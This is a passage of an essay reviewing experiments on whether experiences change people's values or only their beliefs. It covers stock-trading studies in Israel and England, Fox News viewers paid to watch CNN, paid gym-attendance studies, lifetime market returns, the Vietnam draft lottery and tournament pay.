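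The traders dealt with shares and prices rather than peace plans. They did become more engaged with finance, reading more financial news and becoming more likely to invest afterwards. The effect on their votes seems to have been indirect. Traders became more likely to expect a peace agreement to help Israel's economy, though not their own finances, and somewhat more likely to call the economy the country's main issue. Jha and Shayo calculate that these two changes account for about 30 percent of the rise in support for peace initiatives.

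An expectation about the economy is a belief, so the part of the change in votes that comes from expectations is derived. The greater weight on the economy is closer to the change Dietrich and List describe, in which people start to care about something they already knew about. The remaining 70 percent could come from a change in values, or from changes in beliefs that the survey didn't ask about.

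Palestinian and Israeli shares raised support for peace concessions by the same amount, 0.11 on the researchers' index. If mere contact with Palestinian companies had made people warm to Palestinians, the Palestinian shares should have had the larger effect. However, people offered Palestinian shares were less likely to accept them and paid less attention to their holdings, which may have hidden a difference.

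Prior values made some difference. Traders who disliked risk moved further toward supporting concessions, perhaps because they had come to see the existing conflict as a risk. Religious and ultra-Orthodox participants changed their attitudes to the peace process about as much as secular ones did, but showed little sign of changing their votes.

A year later, the researchers reached 943 participants. On a scale where an intended vote for the right counts as 0, the centre as 0.5 and the left as 1, the people with an offer were still 0.040 further left, down from 0.052 at the election. They were also 6 percentage points more likely to read financial news. The traders' shift lasted longer than that of the recruits in Norway, perhaps because the traders could keep up the habit that had changed their views, whereas the recruits lost contact with the women in their squads.

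A similar experiment in England came closer to testing values. Margalit and Shayo (2021), in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, had people invest for six weeks and measured their views on inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success. Their VoxEU article, *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, reports that they assigned 1,560 of 2,700 adults to invest and gave most of them £50 of real money. Sixty percent of the sample had never owned shares. The investors' views moved to the right by 9 to 12 percent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, and the shift largely persisted a year later.

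Two of the comparison groups help explain the change. People who invested pretend money showed no detectable change. People who used the same system to bet real money on the results of American sports teams changed less, and their change could be due to chance. So following share prices with nothing at stake was probably not enough to cause the change, and neither was the excitement of winning and losing.

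People who took part in markets came to think better of them, a shift toward the content of the experience. The shift was larger among left-wing voters, who had the most to object to. The pull rule predicts this, whereas biased assimilation predicts that sceptics would become more opposed. Part of the difference may arise because people who already give the most right-wing answers can't move further right on a survey.

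Information is a serious alternative explanation here too. Investors became more confident that ordinary people can do well in the stock market, and they were about 7.5 points more likely to support letting people invest their national insurance savings in it. Someone who always wanted pensioners to be comfortable could change their mind about that policy without changing their values. Opinions about the role of luck in success are also partly beliefs rather than values.

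The information explanation is strongest for an experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. In September 2020 they paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN for a month. The 763 viewers in the study typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week (Fortune, 2022). More than 300 of them received $15 an hour to switch and took regular quizzes on what they had seen (CJR, *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable*, 2022).

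All the participants had watched less than half an hour of CNN a month, and 92 percent called themselves Republicans. They resemble Ines about as closely as any group in these studies. Their views of Donald Trump and of voting by mail moved toward CNN's coverage, but their attachment to their party and their views on race, climate and policing didn't change.

Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to what they call partisan coverage filtering. They told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that each network chooses what to report partly by whether it helps the network's side. So a Fox viewer who switches channels hears things that Fox left out. Someone who always wanted a competent president, and now learns of the president's mistakes, can think less of the president without changing what they want. The paper's 2025 title, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*,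 also puts learning first.

Whether watching CNN for a month makes people like watching it is a separate question. Broockman doubts that people seek out the other side's news on their own. According to PolitiFact, he told an audience that partisan media have power partly because their consumers "don't want to watch alternatives".

### Paying people to exercise

Gym attendance is better for detecting an acquired taste, because researchers can see whether people keep going once the payments stop. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, recruited students in Chicago and San Diego without telling them beforehand that the study was about exercise. To get their full payment, some students had to go to the university gym eight times in about a month, some had to go once, and some didn't have to go at all. In Chicago, the eight-visit group also went once the week before. Swipe cards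 recorded every visit.

The table gives average visits per week before the requirement and after it ended. "Regulars" are students who had been going at least once a week.

| Students | No required visits | One required visit | Eight required visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, not regulars | 0.06, then 0.05 | 0.08, then 0.18 | 0.10, then 1.09 |
| San Diego, not regulars | 0.25, then 0.56 | 0.19, then 0.40 | 0.20, then 1.41 |
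| Chicago, regulars | 1.84, then 1.77 | 1.87, then 1.83 | 1.64, then 1.57 |
| San Diego, regulars | 2.43, then 2.68 | 2.05, then 2.49 | 1.90, then 1.71 |

Among students who hadn't been regulars at the gym, eight visits produced a large rise in attendance. The rise showed no significant sign of fading over seven weeks of follow-up in Chicago or thirteen in San Diego. In San Diego all three groups received the same 175 dollars, so the money itself doesn't explain the rise.

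One visit had very little effect, which is evidence against the simplest discovery account, in which a single trial reveals a fixed taste. People could still be discovering a fixed taste if exercise is pleasant only for those who are fairly fit. Chapman and Gneezy compare this with downhill skiing, which frightens beginners and thrills people who can do it. In their view, people who learn to ski develop the skill they need to discover a preference they already had.

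The whole effect came from students who had seldom gone to the gym. Regulars who had to make eight visits went slightly less afterwards, and in San Diego there was weak evidence that payment had reduced their own motivation. Eight visits in a month is about what these regulars were already making, so the requirement barely changed their experience, which would explain why their behaviour changed so little. The students who had seldom gone were not necessarily hostile to exercise, since many people who never go to a gym would like to be the sort of person who does.

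People can also go to the gym more often without enjoying exercise any more than before. Chapman and Gneezy point out that someone who has been to a gym several times knows where to park, where the locker room is and when the pool is crowded. Each visit then takes less effort. Visits may also become automatic, as when a student cycles home from campus after class even though she has dinner plans in town that evening.

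Following the students when they move to another city could separate these explanations. Their old routine and their knowledge of the old gym's quiet hours would be useless there. Students who had acquired a taste for exercise should look for a new gym, while those who had only learned their way around the old one should mostly stop. Charness and Gneezy's records ended with the academic year, so they can't be used to test this.

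Chapman and Gneezy nonetheless say that changing people's behaviour can change their motivation. They quote an ancient Jewish text which advises people to do good deeds even for a reward, because "doing so will lead to doing them for their own sake". In the first of the two phases they describe, a person does something they dislike for money or another incentive. In the second, the person finds the activity attractive and no longer needs the incentive. But they leave open whether payment alone can do this or whether the person also has to *want* to change, and they call for research on it. This question is central for a boy like Jonas, who had no wish to become a chess player.

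In a later experiment, payment had no lasting effect on gym attendance, according to Case Western Reserve University (2017), where one of the researchers worked. Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes how the researchers divided 836 people who had just joined a gym into groups. Two groups were offered a gift card, worth 30 or 60 dollars, if they went nine times in six weeks. A control group got 30 dollars whether they went or not. New members expected to go three times a week, but after eight weeks the average person in every group was going about once.

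This result is limited evidence about acquired tastes, because the groups with an incentive went only slightly more often than the control group even while the offer lasted, and the difference wasn't significant. To estimate the effect of extra exercise, a researcher would have to divide the later difference between the groups by the difference in attendance during the offer, which is close to zero here. The experiment shows that modest payments may fail to get people to the gym, but it can't show how going more often would have affected their tastes.

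### When the experience goes badly

Everyone in the trading experiments invested money the researchers gave them, so nobody could lose much. In England, people's values moved by about the same amount however well their investments did. In Israel, people whose shares did better shifted their votes more, but their support for peace concessions didn't depend on the shares' performance.

People who live through bad markets with their own savings at stake react differently. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used decades of American household surveys to compare people who had experienced different stock returns over their lives. Those who had lived through poor returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and if they did own shares, they put less of their money into them. Nobody chooses their year of birth, so this is close to an assigned experience. Everyone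 had experienced the stock market, but whether it had gone up or down determined whether they became more or less willing to invest in it, as the reward rule implies and the pull rule doesn't.

Beliefs explain part of this, because people with bad experiences also expected lower returns in future. But anyone can look up how shares did before they were born, and someone who was only learning about the market should give those years the same weight as equally relevant years they lived through. People don't weight them equally, so if this is learning, it isn't the kind the reflection principle describes. The experiences could also have changed how much people mind losing money, which would be nearer to a change of values.

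The American draft lottery of 1969 also turned men against the war they might have to fight. It gave each birth date a number, and young men with low numbers were the most likely to be sent to Vietnam. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker found that these men turned more against the war than men with high numbers did, and became more liberal. They could still detect traces of the difference in the 1990s. Military service itself didn't explain the effect, so the men were reacting to the prospect of being sent. They had probably learned little about the war that men with high numbers didn't know. But the lottery gave them a personal reason to oppose it, and a man who had always wanted to stay alive could come to hate the war without changing his fundamental preferences. Self-interest is a better explanation for his view in 1970 than for a difference that lasted two decades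 after the draft ended.

Whether people do well may matter in competitions too. Chen and Reinhart (2024), in *Markets and Morality*, randomly assigned workers in several countries to different kinds of pay, including tournaments in which they competed with one another. In poorer countries, tournament pay led productive workers to give more to charity and less productive workers to give less, although the content of the experience was the same for both. The productive workers may simply have had more money to give, since they were more likely to win. But workers in those countries also became more committed to moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, especially about how people should treat outsiders, and nothing in the content of a contest for pay obviously explains that change.
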